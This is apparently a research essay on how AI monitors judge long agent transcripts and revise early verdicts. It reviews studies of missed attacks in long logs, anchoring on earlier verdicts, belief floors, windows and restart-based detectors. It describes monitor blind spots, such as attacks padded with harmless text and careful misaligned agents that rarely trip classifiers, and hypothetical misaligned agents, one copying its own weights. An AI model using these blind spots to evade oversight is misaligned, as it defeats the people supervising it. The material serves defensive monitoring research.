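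How much a higher miss rate on long transcripts matters depends on the miss rate on short ones. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of dangerous runs when they are short and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, and that one run in ten is dangerous. A clean verdict on a short run then lowers the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to 0.2%. If the miss rate doubles on long transcripts, a clean verdict still lowers the probability to 0.5%. If the miss rate rises 30-fold, to 60%, a clean verdict lowers it only to 6.4%, which makes the verdict very weak evidence that the run is harmless.

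A company that doesn't allow for this drop in detection also has a wrong model of its monitor. If a long record reduced the coin-toss classifier's flag rate on misaligned steps from 20% to 10%, which is just below the break-even rate, a misaligned agent would eventually look aligned to that company.

Detection was also worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of a long transcript. With harmless text on both sides of the action, the detection rate fell to as low as 5% for a model that answered without reasoning. The rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. More reasoning usually helped the other models too.

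When monitors missed an obvious attack, they probably overlooked it rather than noticing it and discounting it because the agent had behaved well for so long. They could identify the attack if the transcript stopped immediately after it, even though they had read the same harmless work beforehand, but missed it when more text followed. For subtle actions, the results fit either explanation, because the harmless work that makes the transcript longer also makes the agent look more trustworthy.

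Martin and Roger also tried several remedies. Running the monitor at several points during the agent's work, each time on everything so far, helped because some checks came soon after the dangerous action, but it also causes more false alarms. If each of ten checks has a 2% false-alarm rate and one alarm is enough to flag a run, as many as 20% of harmless runs could be flagged. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had harmless text on both sides. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on artificial examples helped mainly on tests that closely resembled the training data.

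All the models in this study now have successors, which may degrade less on long transcripts. Comparisons between transcript lengths are more reliable than comparisons between models, because the study kept false alarms below 2% without measuring them precisely.

### Recording facts before judging them

A long transcript can also make a monitor too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends, then pays them. They created pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or using money from a forbidden budget. They then added irrelevant email and file searches until some transcripts exceeded 50,000 tokens.

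The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, which is the average score of the malicious transcripts minus that of their benign partners. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was clear on shorter transcripts for some violations but fell to nearly zero above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes scored benign transcripts higher than malicious ones. A score with the same distribution for both kinds of agent can't help tell them apart, as with the broken classifier in the coin-toss example.

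The proposed remedy divides the work between two model calls. The first reads the whole transcript and extracts the relevant facts into a ledger, without judging them. The second receives only the ledger and gives the score. With this method, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts. It also avoided refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5, which would not judge most transcripts involving one kind of financial violation, apparently because it misread the request as one to help with the crime. The model did not refuse when asked only to extract facts.

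The comparison probably overstates the ledger's benefit, because some of the gain may come from better instructions. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation, which specified what sort of fact the first call should look for. The ordinary monitor had only a general prompt, which stated that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious. The ledger also gave the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, little help on the harder tasks, and sometimes the facts were worded so neutrally that the second call missed the violation.

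The study tested seven models from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, all of which have successors. Each score came from a single judgment of a finished transcript, so the collapse shows that monitors missed evidence or failed to combine it, but not whether they would have revised an earlier score.

A ledger should still make revision easier, because it records the evidence separately from the verdict. If a coin-toss monitor assumes that the agent never switches, its ledger needs only the number of steps so far and the number that were flagged. If the company later learns that its prior was wrong, it can apply a better one to those numbers without rereading the logs. It could not do this with a note that contains only the verdict "low risk". If the agent can switch, recent flags count for more, so the ledger must also record when each flag occurred.

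### What happens when agents summarise their own history

Experiments on how agents manage their own records suggest what a summary may lose. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that long contexts lead search agents to give premature, uncertain answers, and that managing the context can reduce the problem. But *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit depends heavily on the method and the task. On one benchmark of long tasks, an approach that keeps only the information it predicts will be needed for the next action scored 25 to 28 percentage points below an agent that kept its full history.

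Luo and colleagues' own system, PoS, maintains an explicit belief instead of a summary of events. The belief lists what the agent takes to be true about its surroundings, with a confidence and a source for each entry, and what the agent still has to learn or do. After each observation, the agent proposes an update. A separate component called the Belief Sentinel checks the new and changed entries for contradictions and for support in the record. The agent then revises the update before saving it.

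The system scored higher than every alternative on all four benchmarks with each of three models (Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3). In one benchmark, the agent diagnoses faults in computer services, which is closer to monitoring than most agent tasks. Qwen3.7-Plus identified the fault correctly in 39% of these cases with the full system, 31% with the system minus its consistency check, and 24% with the raw history. The full system used five times as many tokens as the raw history.

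On a medical diagnosis benchmark, however, removing the check lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The check seems to matter most when the environment keeps changing and the agent has to reconcile old entries with new ones. Because it examines only entries that an update adds or changes, it might miss an early mistake that no later update touches.

Luo and colleagues also detect what they call belief trapping, in which the agent keeps acting without making progress. An agent can be stuck in this way while its beliefs are correct, so belief trapping is different from holding a wrong belief. The benchmarks measure whether agents finish tasks or reach the right diagnosis, so they give only indirect evidence about a monitor's beliefs.

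### Scores that carry evidence from step to step

In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a monitor that keeps an explicit score to detect agents that drift from their assigned task even though each step looks reasonable. Nine measures computed from one step at a time did poorly on such runs. The best had an AUC of 73%, which is the probability that it ranks a random drifting run above a random benign one.

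Their monitor uses a language model only to interpret each step. Fixed formulas then turn the interpretation into three numbers, which measure how far the agent has departed from its permitted role, its goal and the available evidence. The formulas combine these into one deviation u and add it to a fading total:

s → γs + u

where γ is a number below 1. The monitor raises an alarm if either a single deviation or the total becomes too large.

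A harmless step adds almost nothing to this total and never subtracts from it, so a good record cannot offset later suspicion, as with Page's rule. Old suspicion also fades. With γ = 0.9, for example, it halves in about seven steps, so the monitor recovers quickly from a false suspicion. But a deviation from 50 steps ago retains only 0.5% of its weight. If an agent does something slightly odd every 50 steps, the total never rises much above the value for one odd step. Such a monitor would miss the weak, scattered evidence that a running estimate is meant to catch.

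In this design, the language model reads the task before the agent starts and lists what the agent must accomplish. If it misreads the task, the monitor compares every later step with the wrong list, so the effect of the early mistake does not fade.

The test set contained 248 runs, averaging only 7.9 steps. In 81 of them, the agent drifted from its task at a known point. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B as the interpreter, the monitor had an F1 score above 93% on these runs in all three domains. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad runs caught. The monitor left at least 95.8% of benign runs unflagged. Both interpreters are small or old compared with current models.

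Another 87 runs were harder to judge because the agent appeared to be checking its work while leaving part of the task undone or continuing after it had finished. The F1 scores on these ranged from 0% to 98%, with a median of 18%. They were highest on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether a task is complete, and low where the monitor had only the agent's own reasoning as evidence, as with the waiting agent. The experiment counted a run as flagged after any alarm, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would correctly withdraw one.

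Other designs carry a probability instead of a score. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses the hidden Markov filter to estimate whether a model's reasoning is still reliable. It adjusts the likelihoods slightly so that no single observation can rule out a state. But each observation comes from the whole text so far, so one early passage can affect many observations. The filter treats these observations as independent, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation, so it may count the same clue repeatedly.

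*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a program that has a language model estimate how strongly each new search result favours an outcome, then adds that estimate to the log-odds. The model sees a summary of the earlier evidence, but the program first removes the current probability from it. Otherwise the model might judge new evidence by whether it agrees with the existing belief, which would count the prior twice. This is a sensible precaution against clinging to an early belief, but the published comparison does not test it separately or establish whether the summary improves the forecasts at all.

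When a monitor gives verdicts at intervals, a wrong verdict stands until the next check. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model adviser that reviewed a programming agent every five steps. The agent had found the bug by step 10, but the adviser missed evidence of this, concluded that the bug had not been found, and told the agent to keep looking. The adviser did not recommend a fix until step 15, when the agent had already decided to stop.

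Liu and colleagues replaced the schedule with fixed rules that check every step for trouble, such as repeated actions or skipped tests, and consulted the adviser only when a rule applied. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, this raised the share of problems solved to 34%, from 29% with the scheduled adviser and 22% with the agent alone. For the two other agents, the gains over the scheduled adviser were two to three percentage points.

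### How good early verdicts are

How often a monitor needs to revise its verdict depends on how often its first verdict is wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 written descriptions of agents' actions, half of which lead up to an openly unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before that act, each of which looks acceptable on its own, and predicts how the run will end.

People averaged an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the open model Gemma3-27B. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. Safety classifiers trained to recognise explicit harm scored between 0.18 and 0.26. A monitor that called every run unethical would score 0.67, so these classifiers would be nearly useless for early warning. The smallest Qwen3 model scored exactly 0.67 in all five domains, which suggests that it called every run unethical.

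Reasoning before answering usually made the Qwen3 models worse, by as much as 0.21 for one of the larger ones, but it usually helped on Martin and Roger's long transcripts. This may be because the tasks differ. Careful reading helps a model find a dangerous action in a long log, but when every visible step has an innocent explanation, reasoning at length may lead the model to accept that explanation. The researchers could not use any model newer than GPT-5.4.

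### Evidence that agents see but don't act on

Agents themselves often fail to correct early mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A problem was noticed in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

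The study's coding scheme separates evidence that no agent saw, evidence that an agent received but never mentioned, and evidence that an agent acknowledged but didn't act on. Only the third category clearly indicates that an agent clung to an early misjudgment, but the 88% figure includes all three. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover. Claude annotated the transcripts and may have missed things too.

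*DERELAB* (2026) isolates clinging more clearly. Models first drew a conclusion and then received new information that should have made them withdraw it. They had to say whether the information weakened the conclusion and whether the conclusion still followed. Two models usually recognized that the information weakened the conclusion but rarely withdrew it. GPT-5-mini answered the first question correctly 95% of the time and the second 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%.

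A monitor that behaved this way might report that an action is suspicious and still return the verdict "safe". That combination can be correct. One flag raises the trusting monitor's belief in misalignment from about 1% to 4%, so it should call the flag evidence of misalignment and still consider the agent probably aligned. In *DERELAB*, however, the new information was supposed to overturn the conclusion. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar failure in conversations, where a model acknowledges a clarification but its answer still depends on its earlier interpretation.

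*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis to medical cases. The models' extra belief in that diagnosis persisted after they had seen all the original evidence, and their accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points. Some persistence is correct, because the misleading evidence is still in the record and Bayes' rule gives it the same weight whenever it arrives. The result therefore shows that misleading evidence does lasting damage, but it doesn't show that the models stuck to an early judgment.

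### Anchoring on an earlier verdict

A second reading helps less if the model can see the verdict of the first. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a line stating that an earlier version had received a low score. The earlier score was random, but the models were not told that. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when the line was included. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect.

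The effect averaged only 0.05 points for code review, compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks. This is mildly encouraging for monitors of coding agents, although each task category had only five texts.

A second experiment used 441 business messages that an older classifier had sorted into three categories. Judged against human labels, the classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 judged these 222 messages, sometimes with the wrong label shown. It also judged the correctly labelled messages, sometimes with a wrong label that the researchers had assigned.

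| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Old errors corrected, label hidden | Old errors corrected, label shown | Accuracy on the other messages, no label | Accuracy on the other messages, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Ignore earlier verdicts | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Showing the model the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections under the standard instruction. A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on messages the classifier had labelled correctly, but it did not fully restore the model's ability to correct old errors. In a test with numerical scores, neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. The surest remedy is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt.

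This experiment isolates clinging fairly well, since the messages stayed the same and only the earlier verdict changed. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the old classifier was right about half the time. Its label therefore carried some information, and a sensible judge who trusted it a little would also have corrected fewer of its errors. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so they measured the harm of following earlier verdicts but not the benefit.

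When a monitor rereads a transcript, its earlier verdict mostly repeats evidence that is still in the transcript, so giving the verdict extra weight counts that evidence twice. The earlier verdict is useful only if the monitor noticed something on the first reading that it might miss on the second. A note recording what the monitor found, and where, would keep this benefit and influence the second verdict less.

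Earlier judgments can influence a model even when they concern different cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Temkit in which positive or negative turns earlier in a conversation shifted later verdicts in 12 models, most of all on items the model was uncertain about. Earlier cases can also shift judgments in the opposite direction. In the paper's own experiments, which varied the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes separately, the two had opposite effects. The paper also cites work in which models gave documents lower relevance scores after reading highly relevant ones. A monitor that reads a transcript in pieces might likewise judge a mildly suspicious piece harmless because the one before it was much worse.

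### When models change their minds too easily

A monitor that abandons correct verdicts departs from Bayes' rule, as does one that clings to wrong verdicts, and it is no safer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites research finding that models often form assumptions early and become less reliable as more information arrives, but that in clinical conversations they may also abandon a correct early assessment after a later suggestion. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) measures separately whether a model keeps a correct answer despite wrong suggestions and whether it switches to the correct answer when that arrives late. Splitting a decision into simple questions improved performance on each question, but asking them all in one conversation made the models less reliable.

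In simulated court trials, models gave up strong conclusions too readily. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models approximated Bayes' rule fairly well but became much less likely to convict a defendant when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should make no difference. The deviation remained even when the models were prompted to follow the rule.

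Some newer models seem to be less affected by the order of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models short descriptions of research findings and checked whether a finding had more influence when it came first, and whether opposing findings combined correctly. On one of these checks, the deviation was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. A deciban is a unit of evidence equal to about 0.23 in log-odds, so these deviations are about 0.06 and 0.13 in log-odds. Both are smaller than the effect of a single quiet step in the coin-toss example. However, the test used four short findings, which are much easier to judge than a week of logs.

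### Measuring entrenchment without knowing the truth

Most of these tests require someone to know the correct answer, but *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that does not. If a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, nobody can predict from its current belief alone whether that belief will rise or fall, because the reasoner should already have made any predictable change. The paper therefore fits a straight line across many questions to predict the change in belief from the initial belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further, or low ones to fall further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

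A separate model read each model's reasoning and estimated its belief at the beginning and the end. The slopes were positive for many models, including versions of GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Gemini, in forecasting, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. Where the truth was known, answers were less accurate when entrenchment was greater.

A positive slope can also arise when the updates are correct but the initial beliefs are too cautious. Suppose a forecaster assigns 60% to events that happen 90% of the time and 40% to events that happen 10% of the time. As good evidence arrives, the higher beliefs will rise on average and the lower ones will fall, even if the forecaster applies Bayes' rule perfectly at every step. A company that used this measure on its monitors would need to check their calibration as well, or it might mistake excessive initial caution for a later tendency to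 cling to beliefs.

### Models that track a hidden Markov state

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison with the exact filter in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. The prompts contained only the letters, so each model had to infer both the process's rules and its current state.

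The models' predictions of the next letter improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the exact filter's belief from the models' internal activations, with a fit of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the encoded belief with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, so the models were using this information.

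The models' predictions were less accurate than those internal beliefs would allow. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a predictor that remembers only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues stress that equal accuracy doesn't mean the model itself remembers only those letters. They also chose processes the models could predict well, so the models may do worse on others.

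If a monitor's verdicts depended on only the last five observations, it could never overcome a confident prior. In the coin-toss example, five flags in a row add 6.9 to the log-odds, but a monitor that starts every calculation from 1 in 10,000 needs to add 9.2 to reach even odds. If its activations contained the longer record, a probe might recover a better estimate than the verdict the model writes. The experiment makes this plausible for sequences of two or three letters, which are far simpler than an agent's transcript.

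## Designing and testing a monitor that can revise its early judgment

A developer can seldom change how a language model weighs evidence internally, but can decide how confident the monitor may become, how quickly it discounts old evidence, how much of the record it reads, and whether anyone rereads that record without knowing the monitor's verdict. Each of these choices can help the monitor recover faster from an early mistake, but doing so causes more false alarms, loses evidence or takes more computing.

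### A lower limit on every hypothesis

A belief floor is the smallest probability that a monitor may give any hypothesis. Even-Dar and colleagues create one by mixing in the uniform distribution, but a program can also raise any probability that falls below the floor.

After 1,000 aligned steps, the coin-toss monitor that assumes no switching takes about 670 misaligned steps to recover. If its probability of misalignment is kept at or above 0.1%, its log-odds cannot fall below −6.9, and it recovers in about 49 steps.

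With the floor, this monitor is Page's cumulative sum with the floor in place of zero. Page's guarantee on false alarms therefore still applies, with a threshold equal to the distance in log-odds from the floor to the alarm. The delays below are that distance divided by 0.140 nats, the average amount that a misaligned step adds.

| Floor | Floor to even odds | Floor to an alarm at 99% | Average steps between false alarms at 99% |
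|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 steps | 66 steps | at least 9,800 |
| 0.1% | 49 steps | 82 steps | at least 99,000 |
| 0.01% | 66 steps | 99 steps | at least 990,000 |

Even-Dar and colleagues suggest setting the uniform share to t/log N, where t is the error in the monitor's transition table, in nats, and N is the number of states. The mixing then adds no more error than the table already does. For a coin-toss monitor that assumes half the true switch rate, t is 0.00019, so the probability of each state never falls below about 1 in 7,000. The rule can't be used for a monitor that assumes no switching, because t is then infinite.

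A floor keeps recovery possible, but the monitor still needs evidence to recover. The careful agent that trips the classifier on 8% of steps would keep the monitor near its floor indefinitely, because the monitor counts those steps as signs of alignment. A floor also protects only the hypotheses on the monitor's list. If the monitor is a language model, the surrounding program should enforce the floor, because a model instructed to do so in its prompt may still write "no risk".

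### An assumed switch rate

The other way to limit confidence is to assume that the agent might change. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied a forecaster that follows whichever of several experts is currently predicting best. At each step, their fixed-share algorithm moves a small share of each expert's weight to the others, so no weight becomes too small to recover. When the experts are two hypotheses, this is the same as the filter's prediction move.

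Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, compared weight sharing with a hard floor and found nearly identical guarantees. Their bounds hold for any sequence of losses, even if the agent does not follow a hidden Markov model. The methods still differ when the belief is between the floor's limits, where a floor leaves the evidence unchanged but weight sharing pulls the belief towards even odds. Glaze and colleagues found that full accumulation up to a limit approximates the exact filter better when evidence is strong, and that steady fading approximates it better when evidence is weak.

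An ideal monitor that always knows the agent's state gives a baseline for measuring how much a switch rate of q can worsen the monitor's forecasts of the next flag. The probability the monitor assigns to a whole record is at least the ideal monitor's probability multiplied by 1/2 for the unknown starting state, q for each real switch and 1 − q for each other step. Its total log loss can therefore exceed the ideal monitor's by at most log 2 nats, plus log(1/q) nats per switch and log(1/(1 − q)) nats per other step.

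Leaving out the log 2, the limit for 1,000 steps with one switch is 7.9 nats at q = 0.001, 13.8 at q = 0.000001 and 54 at q = 0.05. It is lowest when q equals the number of switches divided by the number of opportunities to switch. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) gives the same tuning. Setting q too low adds a few nats to the limit for each switch, whereas setting it too high adds some for every step. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) likewise finds that the bound grows linearly with time unless the switching rate is well chosen.

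The limit of 54 nats overstates the loss. A monitor that stayed at 50% throughout would lose only 0.022 nats per misaligned step and 0.032 per aligned one, or at most 32 nats over the whole record. But q = 0.05 may still be a poor choice, because the limit it guarantees is higher than the loss from never updating.

### The cost of forgetting too fast

When the assumed switch rate q is 0.05, the prediction step limits the odds of misalignment to 0.95/0.05 = 19, however much evidence came before. One flag multiplies the odds by 4, so they never exceed 76, a probability of about 98.7%, and an alarm set at 99% never sounds. Under an endless run of flags, the belief approaches 98.3%. For any run of flags to reach 99%, q would have to be below about 2.9%.

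The belief is usually far below that ceiling. During a long misaligned spell, the average evidence balances the pull towards even odds when the belief is about 76%, and during a long aligned spell when it is about 30%. With q = 0.001, the balance points are 99.3% and 1.0%.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 90% lets the alarm sound but also makes false alarms more likely. From a belief of 30%, three flags in a row are enough to trigger it, and an aligned agent produces three in a row about once every 8,400 steps. During an aligned spell, the monitor with q = 0.001 typically starts a step with a belief of 1%, and it takes seven flags in a row to pass 99%.

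Fast forgetting does the most damage when evidence is weak. Suppose the monitor knows that a careful misaligned agent has a flag rate of 8%, so each of its steps adds 0.008 nats on average. At q = 0.05, old evidence fades by about a tenth per step near even odds. The total levels off at about ten steps' worth, or 0.08 nats, and the belief stays around 52%. The same evidence brings the belief to about 89% at q = 0.001 and more than 99.9% at q = one in a million. Glaze and colleagues describe a general conflict between following a steady signal and detecting a change, which is worst when evidence is weak.

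*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* describes algorithms that can soften this conflict when an agent alternates between a few conditions. They mix in the monitor's past beliefs instead of a uniform distribution, so a hypothesis that once explained the agent well keeps some weight and can quickly regain more. This might suit an agent that becomes misaligned whenever it reads one particular document, but it would not help with a condition the monitor has not encountered before.

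### A limited window of past observations

A monitor with a finite window bases each judgment on only the most recent steps, starting from the same prior each time. An early misreading disappears once the step that caused it leaves the window. Such a monitor is easy to build, and if it is a language model, the window also keeps the transcript it reads short.

However, a window discards old observations but keeps the prior. If the early mistake was an overconfident prior, the monitor repeats it at every reading. The table shows how often a coin-toss monitor that assumes no switching within the window would rate a misaligned agent as more likely misaligned than not.

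| Window | Above even odds, prior of 1% | Above even odds, prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 3% of the time | less than 0.01% |
| 20 steps | 20% | 1% |
| 50 steps | 69% | 29% |
| 100 steps | 95% | 81% |
| 200 steps | 99% | 99% |

With full memory, the monitor that starts at 1 in 10,000 recovers after about 70 steps on average. With a window of 20 steps, it almost always trusts the agent, however long the deployment lasts.

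The window must be longer when the evidence is weaker. For one standard detector, *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) finds that the window must be at least as long as the average detection delay of Page's rule. At one false alarm per million steps, that minimum is about 99 steps for the ordinary misaligned agent and about 1,700 for the careful one. *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) also finds that smaller changes call for longer windows.

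The method proposed in *Window-Limited CUSUM* can use a much shorter window because it uses the window only to estimate how the process behaves after a change. A cumulative sum retains the older evidence. A developer could design an AI monitor the same way, with a language model interpreting a short stretch of the log and a program adding up the results.

### How much a finite window loses

Filter stability determines how much a monitor loses by using only a window of the record, because a windowed monitor is a filter that restarts from a fixed prior at the window's first step. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) bounds how much worse decisions based on a window can be, using the expected distance between the restarted belief and the belief computed from the full record. The loss shrinks exponentially with the window's length if the model passes the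 test that combines both tables' Dobrushin coefficients. The coin-toss example fails that test, so this result gives no rate for it. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) shows exponential decay under different conditions, some of which hold on every record and not only on average.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, give an explicit formula. For a window of m steps, the loss from using a window is at most proportional to

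(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹, where ρ = Sαβ

Here S is the number of states, α the smallest transition probability and β the smallest observation probability. In the coin-toss example, ρ is 2 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0001, so halving the bound takes about 6,900 more steps. In the filter itself, the gap between two beliefs halves far faster, roughly every six steps.

One step of their proof does not hold in this example. It requires every observation to bring any two beliefs closer together, but a flag moves beliefs of 1% and 2% further apart, to 4.3% and 7.9%. The formula is still valid here because the mixing bound from Chigansky and colleagues does not need that step and gives a faster rate.

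Jordan and Kamgarpour also simulated a small problem in which the hidden state switches with probability 0.05 and the decision-maker can give up a turn's reward to get a reading that is right 97.5% of the time. The best achievable result improved as the window grew from one step to five. For windows this short, their bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so the simulation is more informative than the bound.

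*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that a short window of recent observations can be enough if the aim is only to predict the next observation. This holds even when the influence of early observations does not fade, so that important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past. For a hidden Markov model with n states, the best predictor that uses the last (log n)/ε observations has an average error of at most ε nats. The reason resembles the limit on wrong predictions. Whenever the windowed predictor does badly, the new observation must provide information about the past, and at most log n nats of that information are available. For two states and an error of 0.01 nats, 69 observations are enough, whether or not the state ever changes.

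This result is a poor reason to give a safety monitor a short window. Suppose an agent tries to copy its own weights in the first week and then works normally for a month. A monitor whose window no longer includes the attempt predicts the next log line almost perfectly, but it lacks the most important fact about the agent. Sharan and colleagues warn that average error hardly penalises a failure to use distant information, and they suggest scoring predictors at selected moments instead. A windowed monitor should therefore keep a permanent list of serious events, stored outside the window.

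### A second monitor that starts afresh

A company can also leave the first monitor unchanged and add another that never sees the first one's verdict. *E-detectors* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a new monitor starts at every step. It builds these monitors from e-processes, which are running measures of evidence. While nothing is wrong, the expected value of an e-process never exceeds 1, no matter when one chooses to stop.

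In the coin-toss example, each new monitor starts at 1, multiplies its value by 4 after a flag and by 0.842 after a step without one. A change late in the deployment does not have to outweigh the good record before it, because some monitor started just as the change happened. A program can add up all the monitors' values with a single running total R:

R → (R + 1) × (4 or 0.842)

While the agent is aligned, the expected total after n steps is n, and an alarm threshold of R = 1,000 gives at most one false alarm every 1,000 steps on average. Taking the largest value instead of the sum gives Page's rule. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) runs one such detector for each stream of data, which would suit a company with many agents. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers changes from an unknown starting behaviour.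 Its method tests each candidate for that behaviour and keeps the weakest evidence.

A company may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, not just the frequency of false alarms. Monitors that start later must then meet a stricter standard, because all the monitors share one fixed allowance for false alarms. *E-detectors* reports that the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the coin-toss example, this adds roughly 66 steps for a change at step 10,000.

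Starting a new language model at every step is not feasible, but regular restarts achieve much of the same benefit. Suppose a new coin-toss monitor starts every 100 steps. If the agent turns misaligned shortly after a start, the newest monitor has seen little good behavior to outweigh the bad. If the agent turns shortly before the next start, a new monitor will soon begin. In the worst case, the agent turns about 60 steps after a start, and the restart schedule adds only about 40 steps to the average delay.

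A monitor can also start afresh by rereading the whole record without seeing any earlier verdict. This keeps the old evidence but takes more computation. The best evidence for this arrangement so far is that GPT-4.1 corrected about twice as many of an old classifier's errors when the researchers hid the classifier's label.

The second monitor adds less if it tends to miss the same agents as the first. If each misses 20% of misaligned agents independently, both miss 4%, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. Using a different model family and a different source of observations should lower the correlation. If either monitor can raise an alarm and each wrongly flags 5% of aligned agents, the company may have to review up to 10% of them. A human who reviews only disagreements would miss the agents that both monitors misjudge, so the human also needs to check some cases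 where the monitors agree.

### A test with opposite starting beliefs

The definition of filter stability suggests a direct test of whether a monitor recovers. The design below is a proposal that none of the studies described so far has tried on an AI monitor, but it has a precedent in numerical work on filters. *Probing robustness of nonlinear filter stability numerically using Sinkhorn divergence* (2022) runs the same filtering algorithm from different initial distributions on the same observations and tracks the distance between the results.

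1. Collect long transcripts of agents whose true state the developer knows, for example because a red team planted a hidden goal in some of them.
2. Give copies of one monitor the same transcript with opposite summaries of earlier reviews. One summary reports no sign of misalignment and the other reports strong signs. A third copy gets no summary.
3. Record each copy's probability of misalignment at fixed points, such as after 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps.
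4. Estimate how quickly the gap between the copies closes and how much of it remains.

The summaries should contain only verdicts. If they mentioned facts, the copies would have different evidence, and a lasting gap between their scores could be correct. The score at each point should come from a separate branch of the conversation, because a monitor that sees its own earlier scores may anchor on them.

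A sensible monitor will give the summaries some weight, so the developer needs a benchmark. Suppose the developer states in the prompt that half of all agents are misaligned and that earlier reviews were right 90% of the time. An exact filter would then start with a 10% or 90% probability that the agent is misaligned, depending on the earlier review. If the agent is misaligned and never switches, the gap between two exact coin-toss filters that start at these values and receive average evidence falls from 80 percentage points to 66 after ten steps, 35 after 20, 12 after 30 and less than one after 50.

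As these figures show, the gap may close slowly at first even when the monitor makes no mistakes. Once it shrinks steadily, the developer can fit a curve of the form

gap after n steps = remainder + (initial gap − remainder) × rⁿ

Suppose the gap is 60 points at the start of the fit, and 40, 30 and 25 points after 50, 100 and 150 steps. Each drop is half the previous one, so the gap is approaching 20 points. A developer who looked only at the drop from 60 to 25 might wrongly expect the gap to close.

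Two copies can also agree on a wrong answer, so the true state must be known. Dixon recommends scoring beliefs separately from decisions, with the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) or the logarithmic score. If both copies end up giving a misaligned agent a 10% chance of being misaligned, the gap between them is zero, but each has a logarithmic score of 2.30 nats, where lower is better. A monitor that always answered 50% would score 0.69.

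*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of how to build the transcripts. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, one misbehaving and one benign, and reports the miss rate and false alarm rate of 22 language models. Because both responses in a pair are to the same task, a monitor can't score well just by recognising suspicious topics. The benchmark includes cases of a model gaming its instructions only if two experts both judged the gaming to be deliberate. But most of the responses are at most a few thousand tokens long, so a test of recovery would need much longer ones.

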